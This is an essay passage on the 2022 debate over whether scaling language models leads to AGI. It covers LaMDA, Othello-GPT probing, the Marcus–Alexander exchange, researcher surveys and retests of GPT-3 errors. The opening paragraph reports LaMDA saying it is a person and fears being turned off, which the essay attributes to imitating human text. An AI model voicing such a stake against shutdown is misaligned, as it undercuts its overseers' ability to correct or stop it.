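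Lemoine gave Google transcripts, one of which includes statements by the chatbot that it is a person and is afraid of being turned off, according to *LaMDA Comes Alive?*, a news summary from DeepLearning.AI. He hired a lawyer to defend LaMDA's right to exist and spoke to a member of the House Judiciary Committee about what he considered Google's unethical treatment of the chatbot. Google put him on leave for breaking confidentiality. In a statement that KTVZ quoted in *No, Google's AI is not sentient*, the company said a team that included ethicists had reviewed his concerns and found that the evidence did not support them. Google had dismissed him by the end of July, according to Prater's later article, *Google's AI chatbot*.

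Almost all AI researchers thought Lemoine was wrong, as Kahn (2022) reported in *A.I. experts say the Google researcher's claim that his chatbot became 'sentient'*. The transcripts are weak evidence that LaMDA was sentient. It had learned to continue conversations written by people, who say they have feelings and fear death, so it would probably say the same whether or not it felt anything. For the same reason, a denial would not have shown that it had no feelings. Researchers call the tendency to see a mind behind such sentences the Eliza effect, after the 1960s chatbot.

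The affair changed little in the debate about AGI. Lemoine claimed that LaMDA was sentient and Google denied it, but the answer would not have affected how well LaMDA could reason.

### Hofstadter's change of mind

On 9 June, two days before the Post's story, The Economist published two essays on the same subject, one of them by Agüera y Arcas. In *Artificial neural networks are making strides towards consciousness* (2022), he described a chat with LaMDA about three children in a kindergarten playground. He asked what each child was thinking and what they thought of one another, and LaMDA's answers were sensible. He took this as a sign of theory of mind, the ability to work out what others think and feel, which some theorists consider a key to consciousness.

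The other essay was by Douglas Hofstadter, whose failed forecast about chess Scott Alexander had cited. Hofstadter and a colleague had asked GPT-3 absurd questions, such as when the Golden Gate Bridge had been transported across Egypt for the second time, and GPT-3 answered that one with a date. A person would have noticed that the question made no sense. Hofstadter concluded that GPT-3 was "cluelessly clueless", meaning that it was unaware of its own lack of understanding.

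The neuroscientist Erik Hoel objected in *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* that slightly different prompts produced sensible answers to the same questions. He argued that a person who answers a question tries to get it right, so a silly answer reveals something about the person's mind. A language model continues whatever text it receives, and the best continuation of an absurd quiz may be an absurd answer. Hoel is right that one prompt shows little about what a model can do, but Hofstadter's examples do show that GPT-3 did not reliably separate sense from nonsense unless prompted to. That is a serious fault in a system people might rely on for facts.

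Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist who took part in an email discussion with Hofstadter that summer, reported that Hofstadter was already "terrified" of how powerful later systems like GPT-3 might become, more so than Marcus, Davis or Pinker were.

A year later, Hofstadter said publicly that he had been wrong about what such networks could do. He had argued for decades that thought depends on loops, in which a mind represents its own activity and responds to it. In a transformer, signals pass only from the first layer to the last. According to the extracts in *Douglas Hofstadter changes his mind on deep learning and AI*, he said that he would never have expected deep thinking to come out of such a network, and "that just shows that I'm naive". A commenter on the extracts pointed out that each token the network produces goes back into its input, which creates a loop and lets later processing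 depend on earlier results.

Hofstadter's change of mind is striking because he had thought about the subject for half a century, but it was a reaction to what the new models could do, not a new argument about how they do it.

### A network that learned Othello

In October 2022 Mitchell and Krakauer outlined the disagreement, which divided specialists almost evenly. Some people, they wrote, think it is a category error to say that a language model understands anything. A model can use the word "tickle", but people understand the word by connecting it to a sensation. Others think that models may form concepts like those people use, even without physical experience. Enormous numbers of statistical correlations might also serve the same function as concepts, or support a new kind of understanding that people do not have.

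Mitchell and Krakauer described human understanding as relying on compact models of causes. For example, Ptolemy predicted the planets' positions with a complicated system of circles on circles. Kepler replaced it with ellipses, and Newton explained the ellipses with gravity. Mitchell and Krakauer thought that the language models of 2022 largely lacked this kind of knowledge. They also thought that existing psychological tests could not settle the question, and that researchers needed new methods for examining the mechanisms of understanding.

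Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) did so for a very small world in an experiment from the same month, *Emergent World Representations*. They trained a language model on the board game Othello, in which two players take turns placing black and white discs on a 64-square board. Each move has to trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between two of the player's own, and the trapped discs then change colour. Whether a move is legal therefore depends on the colours of discs all over the board, which can change many times in a game.

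The model, Othello-GPT, had the same basic design as GPT-2 but only eight layers. Its vocabulary was 60 tokens, one for each square on which a player can move. It received lists of moves, such as E3 followed by D3, and learned to predict the next one. Nobody gave it the rules or told it that there was a board, that C4 is next to C5, or that discs have colours.

One version trained on 20 million games of random legal moves. Its top prediction was illegal only 0.01 percent of the time, compared with 93 percent for an untrained network. A version that trained on a much smaller set of championship games made illegal predictions 5 percent of the time. To check that the model was not just recalling games, Li and colleagues picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another version without any game that began with it. When they tested this version on games with all four openings,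 its error rate was still only 0.02 percent.

Li and colleagues then looked for a representation of the board inside the network. For every move in a game, each layer produces a list of 512 numbers. They trained a second, much smaller network, called a probe, to predict from one of these lists whether a given square was empty, black or white. If a probe succeeds, the list must contain that information.

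Their simplest probes, which could only add up the numbers with different weights, were wrong about more than 20 percent of squares. Probes with one extra layer were wrong about only 1.7 percent when applied to the network's best layer. Because a probe with an extra layer might compute the board itself from a record of the moves, they also tried the same kind of probe on an untrained network. It was wrong about 26 percent of squares, which suggests that the network had learned to represent the board during training.

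A network can contain information without using it. Li and colleagues therefore used gradient descent to change the network's internal numbers in the middle of a calculation, until the probe's output showed a board with one square altered, for instance from white to black. They left the moves in the input unchanged. If the network was using its internal board, its predictions should now be the legal moves for the altered position.

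They did this 1,000 times with positions that can occur in a game and 1,000 times with positions that cannot. They counted an error whenever the network predicted a move that was illegal on the altered board or left out a legal one. Without the change, the network averaged about 2.7 errors for the possible positions and 2.6 for the impossible ones. With the change, the averages fell to 0.12 and 0.06. The result for impossible positions is especially convincing, since they could not have appeared in its training.

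*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) explained why the simple probes had failed. The network records whether each disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, so its code for a black disc changes every turn. The earlier probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white. Simple probes trained to tell the current player's discs from the opponent's found the board in the same network.

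In the parrots paper, Bender, Gebru and colleagues argued that a language model's text could not rest on any model of the world, because of what the training data left out. Othello-GPT is a clear counterexample to that step in their argument. Its training data consisted of lists of moves, which left out the board, but the network reconstructed it. The octopus argument still holds in its strict form, since Othello-GPT could not pick out a real disc on a table. But it matters more for ability that the network uses its internal board to choose legal moves, as a player uses knowledge of the board.

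### Whether the models are coherent

Othello is a tiny world with exact rules, and 20 million random games cover it thoroughly, so it is unclear how far the result extends. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) repeated the experiment with several other language models, including larger ones, and concluded that they too had learned the layout of the board. It describes an ideal world model as a homomorphism, meaning that relations between things in the world correspond to relations between their representations.

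Some networks that predict very well do not meet that demanding standard. Keyon Vafa and colleagues, who ran the 2024 experiment with New York taxi routes, devised a test for it and applied it to Othello. Different sequences of moves can lead to the same position, and a system with a true model of the game should treat them as interchangeable from then on. The network trained on random games did well on the test, but the one trained on championship games did badly, although it nearly always predicted legal moves.

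In 2025 Vafa and another group of colleagues tested whether a transformer that could predict orbits, as Kepler did, had also learned Newton's law of gravity. They trained it on simulated orbits of planets until its predictions were very accurate, then trained it a little further to predict the force acting on each planet. A network that had learned the law should have done this easily, but the law implied by its answers was nonsense and changed from one sample of solar systems to another. The network had learned ways to continue an orbit that did not come from one underlying rule.

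The difference between the two Othello networks suggests why such results vary. Random play leads to many strange positions, so a network must track the whole board to predict the next move reliably. Experts avoid most of those positions, and a network can use rules of thumb to predict moves in the rest. Writing is probably more like expert play, since people mostly describe ordinary situations and leave out what everyone knows. A language model may therefore have a good model of things people discuss from many angles but a patchy one of things they seldom need to spell out, such as how to get across Manhattan when a street is closed.

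## How the debate was conducted in public

Most of the 2022 debate took place on Twitter, in blogs and newsletters, and in the press. People often replied to a title or a slogan instead of the argument behind it, which made the sides look further apart than they were. Surveys from that summer suggest that many researchers held views between the two best-known slogans, "hitting a wall" and "the game is over".

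### Jokes about the wall

Marcus's essay "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", published in Nautilus on 10 March, was more cautious than its title. He wrote that the field "may already be running into scaling limits". His evidence was that larger models had become more fluent but had improved less on measures such as truthfulness and common sense. Someone who read only the title could reasonably think he meant that progress was about to stop, and could treat any impressive new program as proof that he was wrong.

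Two such programs, PaLM and DALL-E 2, appeared within a month. That April Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote, "Give me the confidence of a mediocre deep learning skeptic", a remark Marcus later quoted in Fortune (2025). In *Has Sam Altman gone full Gary Marcus?*, Marcus also recalled a joke by Greg Brockman, then OpenAI's chief technology officer. Brockman had posted DALL-E 2's version of the earlier essay's title with the words garbled, an example of the unreliability the essay had complained about.

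Yann LeCun joined in on Facebook on 7 May with a joke about Marcus's title. He wrote that AI was not hitting a wall, and that "cars with AI-powered driving assistance aren't hitting walls, or anything else either". Ten days later, in his own thread, he called scaling insufficient. Marcus pointed out in June that the two of them were in "complete agreement" on this, although they looked like fierce rivals on Twitter. LeCun did reject the hybrid system that Marcus proposed as a remedy, but his joke did not address it.

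Marcus had been harsh too. In his essay he suggested that the hope of doing without symbols rested less on science than on "a sort of historical grudge", and he accused Geoffrey Hinton of harming the field. He also wrote that when he asked Hinton a question during a coffee break at the 2015 workshop, Hinton refused to answer and told him to go away. By guessing at his opponents' motives, Marcus made it easier for them to respond to him personally and ignore his four reasons for building hybrids.

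The bad feeling lasted into 2025. In November 2023 Altman told an audience in Cambridge that AGI would need another breakthrough, and Marcus announced that Altman had "gone full Marcus". Altman had also said that language models could still improve a great deal, so this time Marcus was turning a qualified statement into a slogan. After Marcus criticised one of Altman's essays in 2025, Altman wrote that he couldn't tell whether Marcus was "a troll or just extremely intellectually dishonest", as Wilkins reported in *Sam Altman Goes Off at AI Skeptic*.

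### How a tweet became a Google announcement

Nando de Freitas wrote "The Game is Over!" in reply to Tristan Greene, a columnist for the technology site The Next Web, and began his answer with the words "My opinion". Greene had compared Gato to a games console that stores 600 different games, and saw nothing in the model that pointed towards AGI.

Greene responded with a second article in The Next Web. He printed the thread in full and noted that DeepMind had called Gato a "generalist" without claiming that it had general intelligence. But he opened by saying that, according to de Freitas, humanity was apparently about to solve AGI "within our lifetimes", though de Freitas had given no date. Greene himself called machines like Gato no more intelligent than a toaster.

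Another site, Futurism, ran an article by Noor Al-Sibai under the headline *Google Says It's Closing in on Human-Level Artificial Intelligence*. Al-Sibai acknowledged in the article that DeepMind had not gone that far, but added that it seemed only a matter of time before Google did. Al-Sibai also reported that de Freitas had endorsed a claim by Ilya Sutskever that some neural networks may already be "slightly conscious". De Freitas had written only that Sutskever "is right", followed by a picture of a cat, and had not explained what Sutskever was right about.

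The thread also led Marcus to start a newsletter. In the first issue, which Greene quoted at length, Marcus called de Freitas's position "Scaling-Uber-Alles" but immediately admitted that the name was "not entirely fair", because de Freitas knew that making models bigger would not be enough. He criticized Gato more harshly, writing that if either of his children routinely made errors like those of the new systems, he would take the child to a neurologist at once.

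Marcus left out the concession when he retold the story. Later in 2022 he wrote that de Freitas had "declared AGI victory", and in 2023 he wrote that a DeepMind executive had declared AGI basically solved. In the 2022 account he reduced the thread's list of unsolved problems to more data, more efficiency and bigger servers, leaving out smarter memory and more kinds of input. Marcus says de Freitas never replied to him. The two therefore never discussed the most useful question the thread raised, which was how much new research "scale" was supposed to cover.

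### Four posts in June

The exchange between Marcus and Scott Alexander was longer and friendlier. It began when Alexander predicted that a slightly better model would correct most of DALL-E 2's mistakes, and bet a reader on it. On 7 June he gave his reasons in *My Bet*, a post on Astral Codex Ten. He described a cycle that starts when someone releases an impressive AI. Somebody else, "usually Gary Marcus", then finds trivial tasks that it fails and argues that they require true intelligence. In his account, a bigger model later does those tasks, and the critics look for new ones. Alexander also called Marcus "a legend" and stressed that Marcus might still be right.

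Marcus replied the next day in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, cheerfully accepting that he had a "shtick" but pointing out that much of the work was also Ernest Davis's. He agreed that newer models gave more correct answers, but denied that they had gained any real understanding of the world. Alexander answered within days in *Somewhat Contra Marcus On AI Scaling*, the Astral Codex Ten post with the five forecasts. Marcus then used *Does AI really need a paradigm shift?* to give his own probabilities for some of them.

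Marcus also complained that Alexander, who had a reputation for presenting opponents' views in their strongest form, had misrepresented him. Alexander had described Marcus as saying that GPT's failures "prove" that purely statistical AI is a dead end. Marcus said he would never claim to have proved anything. In his view, researchers had given scaling a very good try, with more money than almost any earlier project, and the failures were evidence that they should consider alternatives.

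Alexander replied in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 228* that he had used "prove" to mean that the evidence was strong enough to assert the conclusion without qualification. He thought this use was usually acceptable, but he changed "prove" to "provide evidence" because Marcus felt misrepresented.

The change matters because Alexander's main reply fully answers only a claim of proof. He argued that GPT-3's mistakes did not show that a much larger model would make them too, but repeated failures can make a conclusion more likely without proving it. Alexander corrected the word and kept the reply, so in part of his post he now argues against a stronger claim than the one he attributes to Marcus. But readers had some reason to think Marcus was claiming something close to proof, since he had called GPT-2's failures "a clear sign" that it was time to consider different approaches and had put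 no qualification in his March title.

### Testing models through other people's accounts

Marcus's more serious complaint was that companies would not let him and Davis test their models. When they asked OpenAI for access to GPT-3 in 2020, Brockman replied that the company would definitely invite them and give them "special priority", because fair criticism helps progress. According to Marcus, Brockman never followed up. OpenAI opened GPT-3 to everyone in November 2021, about 18 months after announcing it.

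Someone on Twitter had let Marcus and Davis run about 150 examples through GPT-3. For DALL-E 2, they relied on Scott Aaronson, who had access, and tried only 14 descriptions because they did not want to impose on him. Marcus also asked a Google researcher for access to Imagen and got no answer. Marcus called all this scandalous. Alexander, who had been given access to some of OpenAI's tools, wrote that the company's refusal "boggles me".

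By June 2022 the complaint about GPT-3 was partly out of date, since Davis had signed up and was testing it again, but it still applied to the image generators. The restrictions also weakened the evidence. A language model can answer the same question differently each time, so a handful of trials can show that it sometimes makes a certain mistake but not how often. Marcus admitted that he and Davis could form only "a pretty good hunch". The companies also kept their training data secret, so outsiders could not check whether a newer model had improved or had just seen the critics' published examples. Alexander tried to get round this by asking similar questions as well as the original ones.

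Much of the debate consisted of people swapping examples of the models' striking successes and silly mistakes. The companies that built the models were partly responsible for this, because they could have let their critics run larger tests.

### The critics who were left out

Marcus also objected that Alexander had made him look like "a lone, lunatic voice". He named ten other critics, eight of them women. They included Melanie Mitchell, Emily Bender and Timnit Gebru, as well as Judea Pearl, a computer scientist who argues that current models lack an understanding of cause and effect, and Dieuwke Hupkes of Meta, who studies how poorly language models generalise. Marcus wrote that it was "not a good look" to present the subject as a debate between two white men when so many women and members of minorities had taken part. He added that women and minorities also suffer most of the harm from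 models trained on web text.

Alexander replied that he was focusing on Marcus because he was arguing with Marcus, partly because Marcus had tweeted about him 23 times in six days. He then decided this was probably a sign that he should stop, and said he would do so immediately. Three years later they were arguing again. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 390* records that Marcus had accused another of Alexander's posts of attacking a "straw man".

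Marcus was right that he was far from alone, but his list combined two kinds of criticism. Pearl and Hupkes wrote about what the models could not do. Abeba Birhane, also on the list, had attacked the use of objectionable internet material as training data. One of Marcus's readers commented that this had no bearing on whether scaling would lead to AGI, since a very intelligent program could still be prejudiced, as some distinguished scientists have been.

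In a survey of language researchers that summer, 58 percent of the men but 37 percent of the women agreed that a model trained on text alone could understand language. Agreement was 61 percent in the United States and 31 percent in Europe. A debate among American men would therefore tend to make this optimistic view look more popular than it was.

### Strong words and moderate probabilities

While the posts were appearing, Aaronson discussed the same questions by email with Marcus, Davis, Alexander, Steven Pinker and Douglas Hofstadter. Pinker wrote an essay, which Aaronson published on his blog with his own response and Pinker's reply. Aaronson joked that the two sides accepted the same facts in a different order. One side said GPT-3 was astonishing but only predicted text, and the other said it only predicted text but was astonishing.

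He had also noticed that Marcus's and Alexander's probabilities "differed much more modestly" than their rhetoric. Alexander saw a 40 percent chance that AGI would arrive without another paradigm shift, and Marcus saw a 10 percent chance, so both thought a shift was more likely than not. Asked whether scaling existing networks could produce AGI, Marcus used both rhetoric and a probability in one sentence of his reply, writing "no way" and then that the odds were less than 20 percent.

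Aaronson's remark fits Alexander's and Marcus's views on symbols less well, because the two disagreed. Alexander thought it 66 percent likely that AGI would descend from deep learning without anyone deliberately adding the kind of symbolic system Marcus wanted. Marcus gave an 80 percent chance that AGI would have to include symbol manipulation.

The gap between 10 and 40 percent is larger than it looks, because 10 percent means odds of 1 to 9 and 40 percent means odds of 2 to 3, which are six times as high. Moving from Marcus's figure to Alexander's would require evidence that is six times as likely if no paradigm shift is necessary as if one is. The disagreement is substantial, but it doesn't make either view absurd.

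Aaronson explained the difference in tone by comparing it to the start of the COVID-19 pandemic. In what he called "February 2020 mode", people look for the mistake in a simple extrapolation because its conclusion sounds absurd. In "March 2020 mode", they accept the extrapolation and start to prepare. Because the two are only a month apart, a single argument or example can move a reasonable person from one to the other. Aaronson, who was about to spend a year working on AI safety at OpenAI, placed himself at about 26 February.

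Pinker disliked the comparison because infections can be counted, whereas he did not think intelligence was a single quantity that could grow in the same way. Aaronson's explanation leaves out the effect of the medium. Alexander and Marcus gave probabilities only in long posts, and had much less room for them in a headline or a tweet.

On 23 December, Marcus and Vincent Boucher, the founder of the company Montreal.AI, hosted an online debate on AGI with more than a dozen speakers. It featured a wider range of people than the June exchange, including Noam Chomsky, the neural network pioneer Jürgen Schmidhuber, and the computer scientists Yejin Choi and Sara Hooker.

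### What researchers believed

A survey conducted in May and June 2022, when the public quarrel was at its height, is a much better guide to opinion in the field. *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (Michael, Holtzman et al., 2022) surveyed specialists in natural language processing (NLP), the branch of computing that deals with human language. It targeted people who had written at least two papers for the field's main conferences and journals in the previous three years. Of the 6,323 people who qualified, 327 completed the survey, or about 5 percent.

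For each statement, respondents chose "agree", "weakly agree", "weakly disagree" or "disagree". There was no neutral answer, but they could say that a question was badly posed or that they did not know enough. They then estimated how many of their colleagues would agree by choosing one of five ranges, such as 40 to 60 percent. The table gives the share who agreed at least weakly and the average estimate.

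| Statement, in brief | Agreed | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling up existing techniques will be enough to solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% | 47% |
| The field focuses too much on scale | 72% | 58% |
| Researchers should make more use of other disciplines | 82% | 53% |
| A model trained only on text could understand language | 51% | 49% |
| Text-only tests can measure understanding | 36% | 47% |

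Respondents misjudged their colleagues' views most on the statement about scaling. They thought nearly half of their colleagues agreed with it, when only about one in six did. Michael and colleagues suggest that public discussion of large models may not have reflected what researchers believed. The best-known people who mocked Marcus's essay worked for companies that built such models, whereas 73 percent of the respondents worked in universities.

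Part of the error may come from the method. Michael and colleagues counted each range as its midpoint, so someone who had no idea and chose the middle range counted as estimating 50 percent, which pulls the averages towards that figure. This may also explain why the estimate for understanding was so accurate, since the true figure happened to be close to 50 percent. It would also raise the estimate of how many colleagues trusted in scaling and lower the estimate of how many thought the field too concerned with it. Respondents may therefore have made these two errors more because they did not know what their colleagues thought than because they took most of them for enthusiasts.

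The result supports Marcus's claim that many others shared his view, but not the title of his essay. The full statement allowed for any computing power and data that could exist this century and referred to "any important real-world problem", so a respondent could reject it and still expect scaling to achieve a great deal. In the same survey, 57 percent agreed that recent work on large models was a significant step towards AGI. About half thought that explicit representations of linguistic structure would be necessary for some important problems, which is close to what Marcus wanted.

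Researchers were as divided over whether models could understand language as the public debate suggested. The survey statement was about whether some model trained only on text could do so with enough data and computing power, not whether GPT-3 did. Agreement rose to 67 percent for models that also had access to images or other kinds of data. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined and asked respondents to use it as they thought the field should, so some of the disagreement is probably about the word. The low level of agreement that text-only tests can measure understanding suggests that some respondents believed a model could learn to understand from text even though no written test could establish that it had.

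Researchers who thought language models could understand were also more likely to see progress towards AGI and to trust in scaling. These correlations were moderate, at 0.42 and 0.30, where 1 is a perfect correlation. Some researchers fit the optimist or pessimist side of the public debate, but many held some views from each.

The sample has weaknesses. Few of those eligible replied, and 58 percent of respondents were from the United States, compared with 35 percent of members of the field's main association. More than a third had heard of the survey through Twitter. But Twitter users had presumably seen more of the enthusiasm for scaling than other people, and few of them shared it.

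The research group AI Impacts sent its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) to about 4,270 people who had recently published at two major machine learning conferences. The survey ran from June to August and received 738 replies, some of them incomplete, for a response rate of 17 percent. AI Impacts asked when "high-level machine intelligence" would arrive, defining it as unaided machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (Grace, 2022) reported a combined forecast of a 50 percent chance by 2059.

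In the 2016 version of the survey, the date had been 2061, so six years of rapid progress had brought the forecast forward by only two years, to 2059. Grace also warned that the calculation left out answers to a similar question about the automation of all jobs, which had produced much later dates in 2016. The forecast does not show which method people expected to succeed. Someone who answered 2059 might have been counting on scaling, or on a new idea in the 2040s. When AI Impacts repeated the survey in 2023 with about four times as many participants, the date was 2047.

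Doubts about scaling were still common three years after the NLP survey. AAAI (2025), a report by a leading scientific society for AI, includes a survey of 475 people, about two thirds of them from universities. Of the respondents, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to produce AGI. The Decoder reported the result under the headline *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI*. The headline mentioned only language models, although the question covered current AI approaches in general, and it generalized from 475 volunteers to most AI researchers.

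Respondents to the AAAI survey could also choose which subjects to answer questions about. Slightly more than 55 percent, or about 260 people, chose reasoning. Of these, 61.8 percent thought that at least half of the techniques needed for human-level reasoning would have to be symbolic. This gives Marcus's position some support, but only about 160 people held that view, and it is not obvious how to measure what percentage of a system is symbolic. The report also came out in March 2025, before a language model reached gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad, so some respondents may have changed their minds since.

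## Whether errors disappear as models grow

Marcus took the silly mistakes GPT-2 and GPT-3 made as signs of a flaw that making the models larger would not fix, while Alexander expected the next model to correct most of them. Marcus had published his prompts (the opening text he gave the models to continue), so other people could run them again, and in June 2022 both sides did.

### Two lists of prompts

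Marcus published the first list of errors in January 2020, in The Gradient's *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence*. He found GPT-2 fluent and good at keeping to a topic. It completed "I grew up in Athens. I speak fluent" with "Greek", although it had no database of places and languages. But it gave the right language for only one of five less obvious places, Figueres in Spain. It also lost count of objects, and its answers varied wildly from one trial to the next.

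Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of an old idea, associated with the philosopher John Locke, that a mind can get all its knowledge from experience. The network started with no knowledge of nouns, objects or causes and learned from 40 gigabytes of web text. He judged the experiment a failure so far. Ilya Sutskever had told The New Yorker that perfect prediction of the next word "would be the equivalent of understanding". Marcus replied that a system can predict that a number will follow "the total number is" without working out how many trophies are on the table. That was a fair description of GPT-2, but a perfect predictor would also have to get the number right.

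GPT-3 did much better on these prompts. *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reported good answers to every one its author tried, though the author had framed them as a conversation with the physicist Stephen Hawking. In August 2020 Marcus and Davis published new failures, including the fatal grape juice, in *GPT-3, Bloviator* in MIT Technology Review. They concluded that more data had made the model more fluent but not trustworthy.

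Alexander tried nine prompts from the first list and six from the second on the June 2022 version of GPT-3. The table shows five of them.

| Prompt, in brief | Earlier answer | Answer in June 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then one more | "five trophies" (GPT-2) | three |
| Someone from Mykonos speaks fluent... | "Creole" (GPT-2) | Greek |
| Keys left in a pub are now... | in "a little tower in England" (GPT-2) | in the speaker's purse |
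| Where are the clothes I left at the dry cleaner's? | "I have a lot of clothes" (GPT-3) | at the dry cleaner's |
| Don't buy Jack a top, because he has one | "He will get a top" (GPT-3) | "He will like a bottom" |

By Astral Codex Ten's count, GPT-3 now got five to seven of the nine right, depending on how strictly they were marked, and 4.5 of the six. The half mark was for its answer about a lawyer who had only a bathing suit to wear to court. The answer was that a bathing suit was not normal court attire, but that the court might be lenient if the lawyer apologised.

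Alexander blamed some of the remaining errors on the wording. When he asked directly where keys are if their owner leaves them on a table in a bar and goes home, GPT-3 gave the table as the answer. Marcus and Davis had already responded to this defence in 2020. They had got a correct answer about the grape juice themselves by turning the story into a multiple-choice question about dangerous mixtures, but they objected that nobody can tell in advance which wording will work. Their objection is a strong argument against relying on the model, but a weaker one that it lacks the knowledge, since GPT-3 did produce the answer when the question was clear.

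The second retest was also a poor test of the effect of size. Alexander called the newer GPT-3 bigger, but OpenAI had not announced any increase in its parameters. The known change was further training in following instructions, partly on answers that people had written or ranked. The improvement from GPT-2 to the original GPT-3 is better evidence that scale helps, because the two models had much the same design.

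### Retesting only the failures

Davis noticed that Alexander had tried only prompts that an earlier model had failed, so he could find improvement but not deterioration.

Suppose a model has an even chance of getting any question right each time it is asked. It answers 12 questions and gets six wrong, and a critic publishes those six. If someone later asks the same model those six questions again, it will get about three right. Half the errors seem to have disappeared, although the model hasn't changed. The model would also now fail about three of the six questions it first got right, but nobody retests those.

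A score of 4.5 out of six is above the three expected from guessing, but a model that answered at random would get four or more right about a third of the time. Luck is a less likely explanation for the retest of the GPT-2 prompts. GPT-2 had scored 20.6 percent on a small benchmark that Marcus introduced in 2019. A model with that success rate would get about two of the nine failed prompts right on a retest, and would get five or more right only about one time in 50.

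In *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, Davis and Marcus (2022) reran 80 of the 2020 prompts, including those GPT-3 had passed, to check whether any answers had become worse. Successes rose from 45 to 50 percent and clear failures fell from 45 to 40 percent, but some answers did become worse. Asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but five in 2022. In 2020, one of its two answers about drinking juice with suntan lotion in it ended with the drinker in hospital, while in 2022 the lotion had no apparent effect on the juice.

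This comparison was fairer than Alexander's but imprecise. With 80 prompts, the margin of error on the new success rate is about 11 percentage points in either direction, so the result is compatible with no improvement or with a substantial one. Davis and Marcus themselves described GPT-3 as much less likely to give ridiculous answers than before, but the tally didn't reflect this because it counted all failures equally. In 2020, GPT-3 had continued a story about stirring lemonade with a cigarette by having a character start the Cremation Association of North America, which counted the same as a suggestion to eat soup with a fork.

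The original list also had a bias, in the opposite direction to Alexander's. Marcus and Davis (2020) explained in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning* that they first tried their prompts on AI Dungeon, a text game that ran on some version of GPT-3. They discarded every prompt that the game continued sensibly and did not record how many there were. If the game and GPT-3 had always given the same answers, every test on the published list would have been a failure.

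The 45 percent is therefore not an estimate of how often GPT-3 was right about everyday matters. Marcus and Davis called their totals "essentially meaningless" and firmly discouraged anyone from using the list to measure progress, although they used it that way themselves two years later.

### Fixing an example and fixing the fault

Marcus had conceded that newer models got more answers right, but he cared more about whether the general fault remained. He thought it did, because he and Davis could still easily find new mistakes of the same kinds. He saw these mistakes as a result of the fault, just as "a crumbling house follows from a rotten foundation".

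Marcus offered Alexander a bet that, given unrestricted access to GPT-4, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day. Alexander declined because he also expected them to succeed. The bet would not have shown which of them was right, since a model can improve steadily for years and still make mistakes that two determined experts can find in a day.

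Marcus also suspected that his examples might have entered the training data, which OpenAI kept secret. This could have happened when OpenAI trained GPT-3 to follow instructions, because it used prompts that customers had typed into its website and paid people to write good answers to some of them. Nobody has shown that this happened to Marcus's prompts, and Alexander's similar questions were a partial check against it.

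The argument resumed when GPT-4 came out in March 2023. *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs*, another LessWrong post, reported that it had answered all 15 of Alexander's questions correctly. One reader replied that well-known examples were almost certainly in GPT-4's training data by then. Another pointed out that web pages discussing the examples mostly showed GPT-3's wrong answers, so a program that only copied would have repeated the mistakes. A third had changed a couple of the examples and found that GPT-4 did just as well.

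Critics easily found new failures, as Marcus had predicted. In *GPT-4 Can't Reason*, Arkoudas (2023) tested GPT-4 on 21 new reasoning problems and analysed its mistakes in detail. He thought GPT-4 was a real improvement over the previous model but remained highly sceptical that it could reason.

In a different reply to Marcus, Alexander compared GPT-3 with a five-year-old child. The child scored 73 percent on the questions and GPT-3 scored 63 percent, or 11 and 9.5 correct answers out of 15. The gap is small, but the questions were chosen because earlier language models had failed them, not because they were hard for children. The comparison shows that someone with ordinary human intelligence can miss four of Marcus's questions, but it does not show that the child and the model missed questions for the same reason. A five-year-old also learns from her errors and can find her way around a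 house.

One reader of the GPT-4 post made the more useful proposal that if a class of problems stays hard for language models, someone should be able to build a fixed test of them that new models keep failing.

### Larger tests

By 2022 several groups had tested models on thousands of questions instead of a few dozen. In December 2021 Jack Rae and colleagues at DeepMind compared versions of Gopher ranging from 44 million to 280 billion parameters on a wide range of tasks. Size helped most with reading comprehension, fact-checking and recognising abusive language, and less with logic and mathematics.

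Google's paper on LaMDA, by Romal Thoppilan and colleagues, followed in January 2022. Larger versions of the model conversed better, but size alone did less to improve safety or agreement with known sources. Marcus cited the paper in his Nautilus essay as showing that bigger models were no more trustworthy, which is a stronger claim than the paper's finding of less improvement. LaMDA's accuracy rose more when Google trained it to consult outside tools such as a search engine. Marcus could count that as a step towards a hybrid system.

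To check for shortcuts, *A Systematic Investigation of Commonsense Knowledge* (2021) also measured how well a model could choose among the possible answers without seeing the question. A correct choice in that case comes from clues in the wording rather than common sense. After allowing for such clues, the researchers concluded that making the models larger was not enough to reach human performance.

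TruthfulQA, a test by Stephanie Lin, Jacob Hilton and Owain Evans, consists of questions that many people get wrong, such as what happens if you eat watermelon seeds. In their 2021 study, the largest models were generally the least truthful, which supported the sceptics. A model that predicts human writing better also reproduces human misconceptions more faithfully. The best model was truthful on 58 percent of the questions, and people on 94 percent.

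This trend reversed within a year. In a multiple-choice version without worked examples, Gopher scored 29.5 percent and Chinchilla 43.6 percent, although DeepMind had trained both with the same amount of computing power. It had not specifically trained either model to be honest. Hoffmann and colleagues took this as evidence that modeling ordinary text better could considerably improve truthfulness.

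The broadest test was BIG-bench, which appeared in June 2022, in the same week as the exchange between Marcus and Alexander. More than 400 researchers had contributed 204 tasks, including chess problems, proverbs and social reasoning. Larger models scored higher and assigned more accurate probabilities to their answers, but their scores were still poor. On a subset of 58 tasks, Google's PaLM had already scored higher than the average person, though not as high as the best people. Larger models often showed more social bias when a question was ambiguous enough to be answered with a stereotype.

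Scale helped with nearly everything, eventually including truthfulness, but in 2022 it helped least with the kinds of reasoning Marcus had singled out, so these results fit neither slogan.

### Sudden gains and losses

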